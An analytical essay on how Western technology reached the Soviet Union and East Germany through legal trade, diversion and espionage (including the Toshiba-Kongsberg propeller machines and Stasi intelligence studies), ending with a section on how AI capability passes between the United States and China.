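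The memory tester shows how the two overlapped. The ministry that ordered it wanted a sample to copy and more testers for its production lines. One delivered sample could satisfy the VPK requirement, and any testers the factories bought later would not add to the total of satisfied requirements. In one year of the early 1970s, Soviet buyers illegally obtained 30 machines for growing silicon crystals, 99 furnaces for treating the silicon, 10 devices for aligning circuit patterns and three circuit testers. Those 142 machines may not have counted towards any VPK requirement. The trade ministry's 15 per cent share of satisfied requirements is therefore no guide to how much technology came through trade.

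The Office of the Secretary of Defense also believed that illegal bulk purchases "probably far exceed" the VPK's acquisitions in money value. Its own figures do not clearly support this. It valued the diverted hardware at perhaps billions of dollars over two decades, whereas the VPK's purchasing fund was about $1.4 billion a year. The claim could still be right, because the VPK probably spent only part of its fund and the conversion from rubles may have overstated the fund's dollar value. The case that trade brought in more by value than the VPK is much stronger when legal purchases are included, since those for a single truck factory exceeded the VPK's fund for a year.

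### What Soviet buyers could get legally

The Kama truck plant took about seven years to build and used more than $1.5 billion worth of American and West European equipment and technology. The CIA reported in 1982 that the plant had recently begun making trucks to military specifications. Soviet forces were using large numbers of Kama trucks in Afghanistan and Eastern Europe. This is good evidence of military use, but it does not show how many trucks the army would have had without Western help. The CIA thought that legal purchases mostly strengthened Soviet industry in general and affected military technology only over the long term.

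A far smaller legal purchase, of precision grinders for ball bearings, may have helped the military more directly. The 1987 National Academies panel on export controls (the Allen panel) noted that American officials cited these grinders as "keystone" equipment. A few keystone machines can matter a great deal because each one produces large quantities of other hardware. For most other products, the panel doubted that losing a few units would have much military significance, since copying a device usually takes skills and factories that don't come with it.

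The grinders fit this description well, since a few of them could supply all the bearings the missile designers needed. But the CIA did not estimate how much time the purchase saved.

Before 1980 Western governments did not control electronics-grade silicon, the raw material for integrated circuits, and the Soviet Union legally bought hundreds of tons, mainly from the United States, West Germany and Japan. After governments restricted the sales, Soviet buyers continued to obtain silicon through diversion, so a drop in legal sales after 1980 would overstate the drop in supply.

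The line between a legal sale and a diversion was not always clear. The Soviet Union legally bought two floating drydocks big enough to service aircraft carriers, one from Japan and one from Sweden, and assigned them to its Pacific and Northern fleets. The CIA said the Soviets had "diverted" the docks to military use, but did not mention any broken promise to keep them civilian. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989) describes what appears to be the same Japanese sale, worth $48.6 million. Japan's Defense Agency had suggested that the dock could serve military purposes, but the trade ministry let the licence stand.

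Legal business also gave Soviet officials access to things that were not for sale. Soviet customers posted "acceptance engineers" to Western factories, often for a year or longer, to inspect goods on order. Some of these engineers stole production data or looked for people to recruit. About 30 companies owned by Communist governments operated in the United States, where they could legally buy controlled equipment and study it. They broke export law only if they tried to send the equipment or the related technical data abroad without a licence.

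### How Richard Mueller moved computers east

Private traders often supplied goods that the Soviets could not buy legally. Richard Mueller, the West German who tried to ship American VAX computers to the Soviet Union, had worked for Soviet-bloc customers since the early 1970s. By 1978 he dealt almost exclusively with Soviet trade officials, some of whom were intelligence officers under cover. Over the next five years he delivered computers and chip-making equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars. His methods closely match the Office of the Secretary of Defense's general account of how such traders operated.

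A diversion usually began with an agreement in Moscow or another place beyond the reach of Western police. The Soviet side specified the equipment, and the trader worked for a set fee or a percentage of the price. He then made his own arrangements, without the direction Soviet officers would have given a spy. He often had no reason to care whether his customer was an intelligence officer or an ordinary trade official.

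The trader then needed a company that could order the goods without arousing suspicion. At one time Mueller had more than 75 firms in six countries, including the United States. For the VAX deal, his front companies bought seven large computers with related hardware and software.

The paperwork also had to name an acceptable end user, the organisation that would supposedly keep and operate the equipment. A front company could name itself or another false customer. Some traders described an advanced machine as a simpler one that needed no special permission. Manufacturers rarely knew they were taking part in a diversion.

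The trader then sent the goods through one or more other countries, a practice known as transshipment. Each new set of documents made the original sale harder to trace. The Allen panel reported that customs officers were reluctant to open sealed shipments in duty-free zones without strong evidence of wrongdoing. There were also too few inspectors for the volume of trade, and recognising a mislabelled machine took considerable technical skill. Some of Mueller's VAX equipment reached the Soviet Union despite the Swedish and West German seizures.

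Soviet buyers generally paid by letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay the seller once he presents the agreed documents. They offered good but not outrageous prices, and the trader, who bore nearly all the legal risk, could ask for more if the job became riskier. Because Soviet officials had so little contact with the trader in the West, the Office of the Secretary of Defense thought stricter customs and trade enforcement might stop more of these deals than counterintelligence would.

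American officials had identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that took part in diversions, and suspected there were many more. Most of the diverted goods passed through Europe, although routes through Asia were becoming more common. Nearly half of the detected diversions involved computers or equipment for making microelectronics.

Between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, the Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chip-making equipment. The total includes equipment that no government controlled, so not all of it was smuggled. The CIA estimated in 1982 that the chip-making equipment the Soviet Union already had, if combined, had the capacity to supply all the high-quality microelectronics its military needed. Soviet buyers also continued to import finished circuits illegally, perhaps as many as 100 million a year.

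### The Toshiba and Kongsberg machines

The most notorious illegal sale of the 1980s began in 1979 or early 1980, when a Soviet trade organisation, Tekmashimport, asked a small Japanese trading firm to find machines for milling large ship propellers. The firm approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, and the sale did not require a chain of front companies. In *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*, a study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, Wicken (1988) reports that the Soviets insisted on computerised controls from Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, Norway's state-owned arms manufacturer.

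CoCom limited the number of axes, or independent directions of movement, that a machine could control at once. With more axes, a machine can cut more complicated curves. CoCom members could freely sell controls for two axes, but Toshiba supplied four nine-axis machines. Toshiba's contract was worth about $17 million and Kongsberg's about $2 million. Both companies told licensing officials that the equipment had only two axes, and Toshiba said it was for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. It went instead to the city's Baltic shipyard in 1983 and 1984. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (King's College London, 2014) also lists four five-axis propeller machines, worth $10.7 million, which Toshiba disguised as drilling machines.

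False specifications were enough to get the exports through, because customs officers in Japan and Norway relied on the exporters' paperwork. Wrubel points out that the companies did not try to hide the destination by shipping through third countries. According to Wicken, the sale came to light after the trading firm dismissed its Moscow representative, who wrote to CoCom in December 1985. But Pentagon officials said they had worked it out from a series of clues.

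Norwegian police later found that Kongsberg had illegally exported more than 100 control systems to the Soviet Union since 1974. Most had three axes, and Wicken thinks they hardly improved Soviet production technology. But Kongsberg broke the rules for more than a decade before anyone stopped it, so there were probably many more diversions than the known ones.

### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

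Navies find submarines mainly by listening for them, so a quieter propeller makes a submarine harder to track. When the sale became public in 1987, some American politicians claimed that it had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to one-twentieth of its earlier level. Wrubel reports a Pentagon official's estimate that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion in response. King's College London collected other damage estimates, which range from $1 billion to $100 billion. This range suggests that nobody could reliably measure the damage.

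Wicken's evidence suggests that the Kongsberg machines did less to quiet Soviet submarines than later accounts sometimes claim. Bown (2023), for example, writes that Kongsberg calibrated the machines to make Soviet submarine propellers "nearly undetectable". But Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since the late 1960s, and Norwegian defence researchers estimated that many small improvements had halved the noise every three years. At that rate, noise would fall to one-twentieth in about 13 years without a breakthrough. The Soviet navy had also launched the first of its quieter Oscar-class submarines in 1981, before the machines arrived.

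A submarine's propellers, its engines and the water flowing past its hull all make noise. Wicken concluded from Norwegian military assessments that the machinery was the easiest part of a nuclear submarine to hear. Soviet engineers had probably already worked out how to design quiet propellers, and experts in Norway and the United States believed that Soviet workers could finish them by hand, as American shipyards still largely did.

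It is not certain which machines made the submarine propellers. Wrubel reports that American officials first blamed the nine-axis machines but later believed that the Soviets had used the five-axis ones for submarines and the larger ones for aircraft carriers.

The strongest argument that the sale did serious harm is that the machines could speed up propeller production. Finishing propellers by hand is slow, and the Soviet navy had about 300 submarines. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (1987) noted that one or two of the machines could make enough propellers to matter, even if the Soviets never copied them. In this respect the machines resembled the bearing grinders. American politicians also cited a noisy Soviet submarine that an American submarine had followed to port and that was much quieter when it next went to sea. A new propeller could explain the change, but so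 could other work done in the shipyard.

A later Academy panel with access to classified intelligence gave the sale more weight than Wicken did. In 1991 the National Academies' *Evidence on the Acquisition of Sensitive Western Technology* said the Soviets had used the machines to mass-produce quiet propellers, which substantially reduced the American ability to track their ships and submarines. This is compatible with Wicken's evidence if the machines mainly helped the Soviet navy fit good propellers to more vessels, more quickly. The panel's account does not support the claim that the machines caused the whole twentyfold reduction.

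High estimates of the damage were politically useful. Multinational Monitor (1987) reported that the Allen panel's study had greatly encouraged people who wanted looser export controls, and that the Toshiba affair then set them back. Wicken attributes much of the publicity to a Pentagon office that was fighting to keep the controls strict.

### Why the Academy panels seemed to disagree

The Allen panel named espionage, diversion and legal sales as the three primary channels and concluded that espionage appeared to be the most significant. It had reviewed intelligence evidence but did not study espionage in detail, because its subject was export controls. It published no figures to support the ranking, and it asked the agencies to separate espionage, diversion and open acquisition more clearly. The panel appears to have finished its work before newspapers reported the Toshiba sale in April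 1987.

The panel's examples of espionage included two kinds of loss. Fighter-radar documents gave Soviet engineers designs to use in their own weapons. John Walker, an American navy man whose spy ring operated until 1985, sold the Soviets codes and secrets about naval operations. His spying did grave damage, but codes do not help engineers build better radar. The 1991 panel reported that Soviet espionage mostly sought information about Western military systems, codes and war plans, with designs and hardware a smaller part of the effort. Espionage was therefore more important as a threat to national security than as a source of technology.

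The 1991 panel found that by 1990 most successful acquisitions came through diversions and legal sales in third countries. It gave two main reasons. First, much of the technology the Soviets needed now had civilian as well as military uses, so more countries made and sold it. Taiwanese and South Korean firms, for example, could legally sell the Soviet Union personal computers that contained no controlled American parts. Second, the Soviets had lost much of the help they once received from East European intelligence services.

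This finding does not necessarily contradict the Allen panel, which judged how important each channel was, not how many acquisitions succeeded. The two panels also classified cases differently. The Allen panel's definition of diversion covered fraud in licence applications, which would include the Toshiba sale. The 1991 panel called that sale an "illegal sale" and used "diversion" for goods exported legally and then sent on to a forbidden country.

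Legal trade was probably the largest channel by money spent. The eight Toshiba propeller machines cost about $28 million, less than 2 per cent of what the Soviets spent on Western equipment and technology for the Kama truck plant. But money is a poor guide to military value, since the machines may well have mattered more to the Soviet navy than the trucks did to the army.

Hardware counts do not clearly show how much came through legal sales and diverted trade. The VPK programme collected more than 30,000 pieces of hardware in 1976–80, many times the 2,500 major pieces of chip-making equipment that the Soviets acquired over about a decade. But a "piece" in the VPK's count could be a small component, and the VPK's collectors also used legal purchases and illegal trade. Open sources were easily the largest source of documents, since about three-quarters of those in the VPK programme were unrestricted.

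Espionage arguably had the greatest military effect of any channel, at least for individual items. Analysts could connect the F-18 documents to particular Soviet fighter radars. A diverted furnace is much harder to trace, because the chips it helps to make may go into hundreds of different weapons. Judging channels by their best-documented military results therefore favours espionage and probably undervalues production equipment.

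Some gains also depended on more than one channel. According to Wrubel, the Walker ring warned the Soviets that the Americans were tracking their submarines by propeller noise, and Soviet officials then looked for better milling machines. If so, espionage revealed the problem and illegal trade supplied part of the solution, so we can't sensibly divide the credit between them.

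## Did the acquired technology close the gap?

Western technology helped the Soviet Union only as far as its engineers could use it, so a legally bought machine that ran every day was more useful than a stolen blueprint that no factory could build from. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Soviet military research projects used about half of the hardware and a fifth of the documents that VPK collectors delivered each year. Much of what the collectors obtained therefore did little for Soviet weapons, whichever channel it came through.

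### How far behind was the Soviet Union?

Western analysts usually measured the gap by how many years Soviet technology trailed the West's. The Office of the Secretary of Defense reported in 1985 that the overall Western lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years. It attributed most of this change to imported and diverted chip-making equipment.

Two years later the Allen panel, the National Academies panel on export controls, judged instead that the Soviet Union was on average 5 to 10 years behind in most dual-use (civilian and military) technology and did not appear to be catching up. The physicist Roald Sagdeev, who had directed the Soviet Space Research Institute, later estimated that his country was 15 years behind in computing and microelectronics.

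| Estimate | Technology covered | Soviet lag | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985 | Microelectronics | 4–6 years | Shrinking from 10–12 years |
| National Academies, 1987 | Most dual-use technology, on average | 5–10 years | Not shrinking |
| Sagdeev, later | Computing and microelectronics | 15 years | Not given |

The American estimates are easier to reconcile on the size of the lag than on whether it was shrinking. A lag of five or six years in microelectronics in 1985 is consistent with the Allen panel's average. But the Pentagon also claimed that the Soviets had narrowed the Western lead in "nearly all" key areas, and the panel rejected this for dual-use technology. The panel had seen Pentagon comparisons of 20 fields and thought some of them supported other conclusions.

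Part of the disagreement may come from different ideas of what counts as catching up. A Soviet plant that had just installed recent Western machines might look only a few years behind, but it would fall further behind as Western firms moved on to the next generation, unless it could obtain or build newer machines. The Pentagon expected the microelectronics gap to widen, so Sagdeev's later figure does not prove that the 1985 estimate was wrong when it appeared.

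The lag in weapons was smaller. The National Academies panel found that Soviet equipment in service was often as modern as Western equipment, although the West generally led in the most advanced systems. Soviet military projects had priority for money, materials and scientists. Western weapons were also easier to match than Western civilian products, because their technology was often older than what was already on the commercial market. Soviet designers could therefore keep up with Western missiles while Soviet industry fell behind in computers.

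### What a copied chip reveals

Soviet engineers relied heavily on reverse engineering, taking finished products apart to work out how to make them. The Office of the Secretary of Defense reported that most Soviet integrated circuits could be traced to a Western original. The Soviet KR580IK80A, for example, was a modified version of the Intel 8080A, an eight-bit American microprocessor used in many American military systems. The Soviets kept the American part number inside their own to avoid confusion.

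An engineer with a sample chip can open its casing, photograph the circuit and trace the connections between components. Electrical tests show how the chip responds to each signal. With enough patience, the engineer can produce a complete circuit diagram this way.

Engineers can learn much less from the sample about how to manufacture the chip, because it does not come with the furnace settings, the purity standards for the chemicals or the remedies for faulty batches. The National Academies panel noted that even American firms needed considerable time and care to reproduce their own products at foreign subsidiaries, with every process detail and all the equipment. Soviet engineers had to reproduce the chip without the manufacturer's help.

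Denser chips were harder to analyze and reproduce. The Office of the Secretary of Defense expected that Soviet engineers would soon have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, understand how they worked together and master more complicated processing steps. It also expected them to need better Western equipment and more time for each chip.

Copying also imposes a minimum lag. If a new Western chip took one year to reach Moscow and four years to copy, Soviet factories would stay five years behind, however many samples the collectors delivered. If a denser chip took seven years to copy, the lag would grow to eight years. Only original Soviet designs or a faster way to copy could reduce it.

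For the Ryad computers, Soviet and East European engineers copied how a whole machine worked, reproducing the architecture and functions of the IBM 370. Manuals and software documentation can convey much of this, which helps explain the VPK's detailed order for IBM documents. The KGB also obtained disk memory systems that contributed to drives for military versions of the Ryad.

East German engineers had begun earlier. By 1970 they had acquired and reverse-engineered more than a dozen computers, including the IBM 360, according to the historian Kristie Macrakis, whose work Glitz and Meyersson cite. By 1973 the Dresden firm Robotron was producing 80 to 100 computers a year. Copying could evidently put usable machines into production, but not at a rate that would have supplied a whole economy.

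American analysts disagreed about how much such copies mattered. The National Academies panel thought reverse engineering was generally unproductive for items such as dense chips, and that its main military value was in studying weapons. A captured or purchased component could help engineers design countermeasures, or assure them that an approach would work. The Pentagon had argued in 1985 that equipment could be valuable even without the know-how behind it. Its best evidence was a family of Texas Instruments circuits that the Soviets had copied directly. The copies had brought important improvements to Soviet weapons since the mid-1970s.

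Both positions are reasonable, but for different products. A missile designer may need only a modest number of adequate chips and can accept a high price for each, whereas a computer industry needs large numbers of cheap, reliable chips, and its customers soon want better ones.

### Why weapons designers made little use of new science

Alexander's 1982 study for the Corson panel describes a second obstacle to absorption, in the way the Soviet Union developed weapons. Each project followed standard steps from the statement of requirements to delivery. Each step defined the work more narrowly, so a new scientific idea had little chance of entering after the earliest stages. Handbooks also restricted the designer's choice of technologies, components and manufacturing methods.

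The economy reinforced this caution. A designer who asked an unfamiliar supplier for a new component could not count on getting it on time, and the military customer had the authority to insist on the product it had been promised. Using a component already in production was safer. Alexander thought designers often did this creatively, and sometimes with genius.

American specialists who examined the engine of the SA-6, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile, called the design "unbelievably simple but effective". The engine had no pumps, sensors or fuel-control system, so it performed less well away from the speed and altitude for which it was designed. Some components were identical to those in other Soviet missiles that had entered service over more than ten years.

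One exception was the T-64 tank of the late 1960s, which had a new engine, suspension and fire-control system, advanced armour and an automatic loader. Alexander also found that weapons in general were becoming more complicated and that the military was turning to civilian scientists more often. Almost half of the Academy of Sciences' research institutes had done some military work, according to tallies based on émigré scientists' accounts. Most of this work came before formal weapons development began, when researchers could test an unfamiliar technology and reduce its risks enough for a cautious designer to adopt it.

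Alexander therefore gave the Corson panel evidence for both sides of its argument. New science reached Soviet weapons slowly, which supported the panel's view that publishing it posed little near-term danger. But he also concluded that Soviet scientific contacts with the West had become more likely to help the military than twenty years earlier. His study drew together earlier research on the Soviet Union and did not trace any Western paper into a weapon.

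Some channels were worth more to the Soviet Union than others, partly because Soviet scientists were strong in theory, often equal to their Western colleagues, but weak in laboratory equipment. Institutes spent considerable time building their own instruments. Soviet scientists could often have worked out the contents of a Western theoretical paper themselves, but Soviet industry struggled to make instruments like those from the West. The Pentagon's 1985 account also places the main Soviet weaknesses in design, testing and turning devices into products, not in basic research.

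Published science could influence Soviet decisions without supplying a design. Alexander reports that knowing what others are working on, and which approaches have failed, is especially useful to a country in second place. He also retells an American physicist's story about Leonid Rudakov, a Soviet nuclear fusion researcher. An American magazine had named Rudakov in an article about beam weapons. Soviet officials noticed, and Rudakov said the attention secured full funding for a programme they had doubted.

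Engineers told to copy a foreign device usually needed years to do it, and those involved said the work set Soviet science back by almost as long. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev made this complaint about Stalin's order to copy the American B-29 bomber, and people in electronics made it decades later. Alexander warns that the complaint may have been self-serving, since the engineers knew that others were comparing them unfavourably with Americans. It is still plausible, because copying older machines left engineers less time to design new ones.

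The National Academies panel suspected that the same thing had happened on a larger scale. It suggested that dependence on outdated Western equipment, together with the faults of the Soviet system, might have preserved the Soviet lag or even widened it, particularly in computer science. Factory managers often ignored orders to innovate because they feared missing their production quotas. Secrecy kept institutes from learning about each other's work, so a technology one had mastered spread slowly to the rest.

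### Were the savings large?

Soviet ministries claimed to have saved about 1.4 billion rubles in research costs through VPK acquisitions in 1976–80, or about $2.2 billion at the Pentagon's exchange rate for research. The claimed yearly savings doubled over the period, to roughly 400 million rubles in 1980.

The VPK's purchasing fund of half a billion rubles a year totalled 2.5 billion over the same five years, well above the reported savings. The VPK probably did not spend it all, since collectors filled only about a third of the orders each year. If spending was proportional to the orders filled, purchases cost about 830 million rubles and the programme saved 1.7 rubles for each ruble spent.

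Even that return assumes that all rubles had the same value. At the Pentagon's higher exchange rate for purchases, a third of the fund would have been about $2.3 billion, almost exactly the value of the savings, not counting the cost of thousands of intelligence officers. The savings are also uncertain, because the ministries reported them for only part of what they received and probably left out capital costs. These figures are too rough to show whether the programme made a profit.

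The savings were also spread thinly. The Office of the Secretary of Defense equated almost half a billion rubles in savings with more than 100,000 man-years of research. At that rate, the full 1.4 billion would represent roughly 280,000 man-years, or 56,000 people working for five years. More than 4,000 military projects benefited each year, so the average project saved about 14 man-years annually. A few projects, such as the fighter radar based on the F-18 documents, saved far more.

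Western technology also shortened some projects by two years or more, prompted several hundred new ones each year and changed the technical approach of about a hundred others. Yet the Pentagon acknowledged that the Soviets still took about as long to bring an advanced weapon into service. They had apparently used the help to build more capable weapons rather than to field them sooner. Most of the savings in 1980 came from long-term projects for weapons of the late 1980s and early 1990s, so they were partly predictions.

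Hanson's account of Soviet planning is another reason to treat the ministries' valuations cautiously. Once planners approved an item for a factory, they also supplied the money for it, so the factory had little reason to ask whether it was worth the price. Factories often preferred foreign machinery because Soviet suppliers delivered late, neglected quality and provided no after-sales service. Hanson was describing civilian production more than weapons research, but the military ministries depended on much of the same economy. A large saving could therefore reflect how expensive it was to develop something in the Soviet system, as well as how good the Western version was.

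Some American estimates were far higher. In 1984 Air & Space Forces Magazine reported "conservative estimates" that technology transfer had saved the Soviet Union far more than $100 billion in military research and development. Even $100 billion is about 45 times the savings in the VPK's records for five years. The American figure presumably covered more channels and a longer period, but at the VPK's 1980 rate, saving $100 billion would have taken more than 150 years.

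The Pentagon commissioned a separate study of Soviet savings and the cost to the West of responding to new Soviet weapons. The National Academies panel and the experts it consulted found both the method and the conclusions unconvincing. They knew of no persuasive estimate of what the acquisitions were worth to Soviet research.

### Did spying make East German industry more productive?

East Germany offers a better test, because its spies' reports survive in the Stasi's SIRA database and economists can compare its industries with West Germany's. Glitz and Meyersson examined whether industries that received more intelligence later caught up faster.

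They measured total factor productivity, the output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain. A factory that produces more with the same workers and machines has become more productive in this sense. To link the spying to the economy, they took the 2,000 most common keywords in the Stasi's records and matched as many as they could to 16 industries. They compared the number of items each industry received over three years with the change in its productivity gap over the next three years.

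In simplified form, their preferred estimate for 1970–89 was:

*Change in the West–East productivity gap = −0.049 × (items received per million euros of output) + other influences*

An increase of 1.4 items per million euros, one standard deviation, narrowed the gap by about 6.9 percentage points over three years. The gap is in logarithms, so small changes are close to percentages. The calculation accounted for patent applications (a stand-in for each side's own research), the size of the existing gap, lasting differences between industries, and events that affected every industry in a given year.

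Several checks support the view that espionage raised East German productivity. The flow of intelligence was associated with faster productivity growth in East Germany but had no clear effect in West Germany. It also did not predict how 18 other developed countries performed relative to West Germany. It might have done so if the Stasi had simply collected more in industries where West German firms were unusually successful or unsuccessful. Another test used changes in the flow of intelligence caused by the departure of productive informants, which the Stasi had probably not planned. This gave a larger effect, although some informants may have left because West Germany was protecting its fastest-moving industries.

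The total effect of espionage was modest. In the 2017 version of the study, East German productivity was about 35 per cent of the West German level in 1989 and would have been about 33 per cent without espionage. In the version published in 2020, Glitz and Meyersson estimated that the ratio would have been 13.3 per cent lower without espionage, which would reduce 35 per cent to about 30.

The estimate more than doubled between versions. *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary from the Barcelona School of Economics, gives 9.5 per cent for an intermediate version. The effect of one standard deviation hardly changed. *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022), from the American technology-policy institute ITIF, puts it at 7.3 percentage points in the later study. This suggests that the total depends heavily on how the economists simulate twenty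 years without spies, and that the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Electronics is the clearest example of espionage slowing an industry's decline relative to the West without stopping it. The Stasi supplied far more items to East German electronics than to any other industry, yet productivity in electronics fell from about 21 per cent of the West German level in 1972 to 19 per cent in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimated that it would have fallen to 15 per cent without espionage.

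Intelligence helped most where East German productivity was already close to the West's. In the quarter of cases with the smallest productivity gaps, each item had about six times the effect it had where gaps were fairly large. In the quarter with the largest gaps, the study found no clear effect. This fits the idea that engineers need considerable skill to use someone else's secrets. The industries nearest to Western levels included food processing and energy supply, so the result does not show that spying closed the gap in high technology.

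Most items probably made no difference. The Stasi rated only 2.8 per cent of the items it graded for quality "very valuable". These had by far the largest estimated effect, while items of average quality had almost none. However, items with low grades also appeared to help, which is hard to explain and suggests that the grades or the estimates were imprecise.

The study measures the return to information from informants, whether or not it was secret. The embassy source Froebel, for example, sent large numbers of items that may have been public. We therefore cannot tell from the results whether the same information would have been worth less if East German engineers had read it in a library. The results also come from a planned economy under a trade embargo, where legal ways of getting technology were unusually limited.

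The monetary value of the benefit is particularly uncertain. Glitz and Meyersson estimate it at about 7.3 billion West German marks in 1988, compared with the foreign intelligence service's annual operating budget of some tens of millions. The Stasi's own estimate for the late 1980s was just over 1.5 billion East German marks, or about 340 million West German marks at the unofficial exchange rate of the time. That is less than a twentieth of Glitz and Meyersson's figure. Their method counts productivity gains that had built up over many years, which explains some of the difference. Still, the Stasi's estimate was much lower even though the Stasi had every reason to exaggerate its usefulness.

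### Macrakis's case that successful spying still failed

Macrakis reached a harsher verdict from the Stasi's files. As Glitz and Meyersson summarise her argument, the Stasi was good at stealing technology, but its scientific espionage failed because secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs. East Germany put more and more resources into taking foreign technology, and its own innovation suffered.

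The economists found evidence consistent with the engineers' complaint that copying displaced their own work. Industries that received more intelligence later applied for fewer patents. An increase of one standard deviation in the flow of intelligence reduced patent applications by about half the East German average, although patents are an imperfect measure of research.

Zatlin's *Out of Sight* also questions the Stasi's economic value. It studies Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of East Germany's most capable spies, and argues that the agency wasted time and resources because it separated observing from interpreting what it saw. One spy's case cannot establish the average return on espionage, but it shows how information could reach the Stasi without doing much for industry.

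Outsiders found East German innovation hard to judge, as the case of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena shows. Researchers had credited the firm with "remarkable competence" under socialism. It later emerged that the Stasi had a branch office at the company and had supplied it with material worth more than 8 million West German marks between 1977 and 1989.

Glitz and Meyersson consider the programme a success because East German industry would have been less productive without it. Macrakis judged it by whether East Germany became a successful producer of advanced technology, which it did not. Both conclusions can be correct. The economists' figures stop in 1989, before the full damage from neglecting research could appear. After reunification in 1990, East German firms lost their informants and had to compete with Western firms that had decades of experience doing their own research. The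 economists leave open whether dependence on espionage contributed to the East's poor performance afterwards.

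## By which routes does AI capability pass between rivals today?

Artificial intelligence (AI) passes between the United States and China through open research, travelling scientists, legal and illegal trade, and theft, which are mostly the same routes by which the Soviet Union acquired Western technology. The most advanced systems are language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write software or carry out long tasks. To build one, a developer needs good methods, training data, specialised chips and people who can make these work together. The finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with enough chips can copy and run.

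The best-known American developers are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Moonshot AI (Kimi).

### Why methods matter as well as chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. The policy is based on the assumption that a developer without enough chips cannot train a leading model. Officials and researchers therefore often use training compute, the total number of calculations performed to train a model, as a rough guide to how capable it will be.

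Evidence from Anthropic suggests that compute is a poorer guide to capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more out of the same compute. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

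Some of the improvement in AI models comes late in training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results such as correct answers to mathematics problems. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude models had almost identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A rival that learned to do reinforcement learning well could improve a model it already had without paying for a larger pretraining run.

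Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much published methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given result. They trained small models with the public training recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, a developer using only published material could have matched a 2019 result in 2025 with about one forty-fourth of the compute. Their largest experiments used only 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than a 10²⁶-operation training run, so the figures may not hold for leading models.

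Algorithmic progress also complicates plans to control AI by monitoring large collections of chips. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, worried that developers might soon train dangerous models with too few chips for anyone to monitor, which would make publishing algorithms riskier. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so the strongest may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

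### What the leading laboratories still publish

Almost every large language model uses a design called the transformer, which Google researchers described in a 2017 paper. American companies have since become much more secretive. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategically important. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the criteria also changed.

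Anthropic let METR, an independent evaluator, examine how far AI was speeding up the company's research. In the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

The laboratories still publish some technical information. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released charts of how well their models had predicted text after pretraining, going back several years. Such charts help a rival judge how fast the leaders are improving, but not learn their methods. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that disclosing training compute put the company at a competitive disadvantage, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*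 (2026), a Chinese news report.

Chinese laboratories have often published more. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that worked through long chains of reasoning before answering. The company said it had produced this ability with reinforcement learning, but it did not explain how, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, along with its weights and a paper describing the training method. OpenAI's announcement may have helped DeepSeek by confirming that the approach worked. The Corson panel had made a similar point about the atomic bomb. But DeepSeek had published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics early in 2024, so it might have reached R1 anyway.

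The R1 paper then carried knowledge in the other direction. DeepSeek had withheld its training data and code, and within days researchers at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, began a public project to reconstruct them.

### How China reads foreign research

China has a professional system for collecting foreign science from open sources. *China's STI Operations* (Hannas and Chang, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes state institutes that gather foreign papers, patents and conference proceedings and pass the results to Chinese researchers and officials. The main institute dates from the 1950s.

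A Chinese manual for such collectors, *Sources and Methods of Obtaining National Defense Science and Technology Intelligence* (Huo and Wang, 1991), estimated that open sources could meet about 80 per cent of the need for intelligence. This is two practitioners' rule of thumb, and it long predates modern AI. It also concerns how much material is openly available, and the other 20 per cent could include the most valuable secrets.

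Chinese researchers now produce so much AI research that American developers have as much reason to read it as Chinese developers have to read American work. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports a Carnegie Endowment analysis of the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which found that 41 per cent of sampled authors worked in China and 34 per cent in the United States. The figures do not measure the quality of the papers, or how much of each country's best work its laboratories keep secret.

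Nobody has published a count of how many advances in either country's models began with a paper from the other, and engineers rarely cite everything that influenced a commercial model.

### Open-weight models and the gap behind the leaders

When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download the finished model, run it on their own chips, and train it further for a particular purpose. The developer cannot take the model back or see how people use it.

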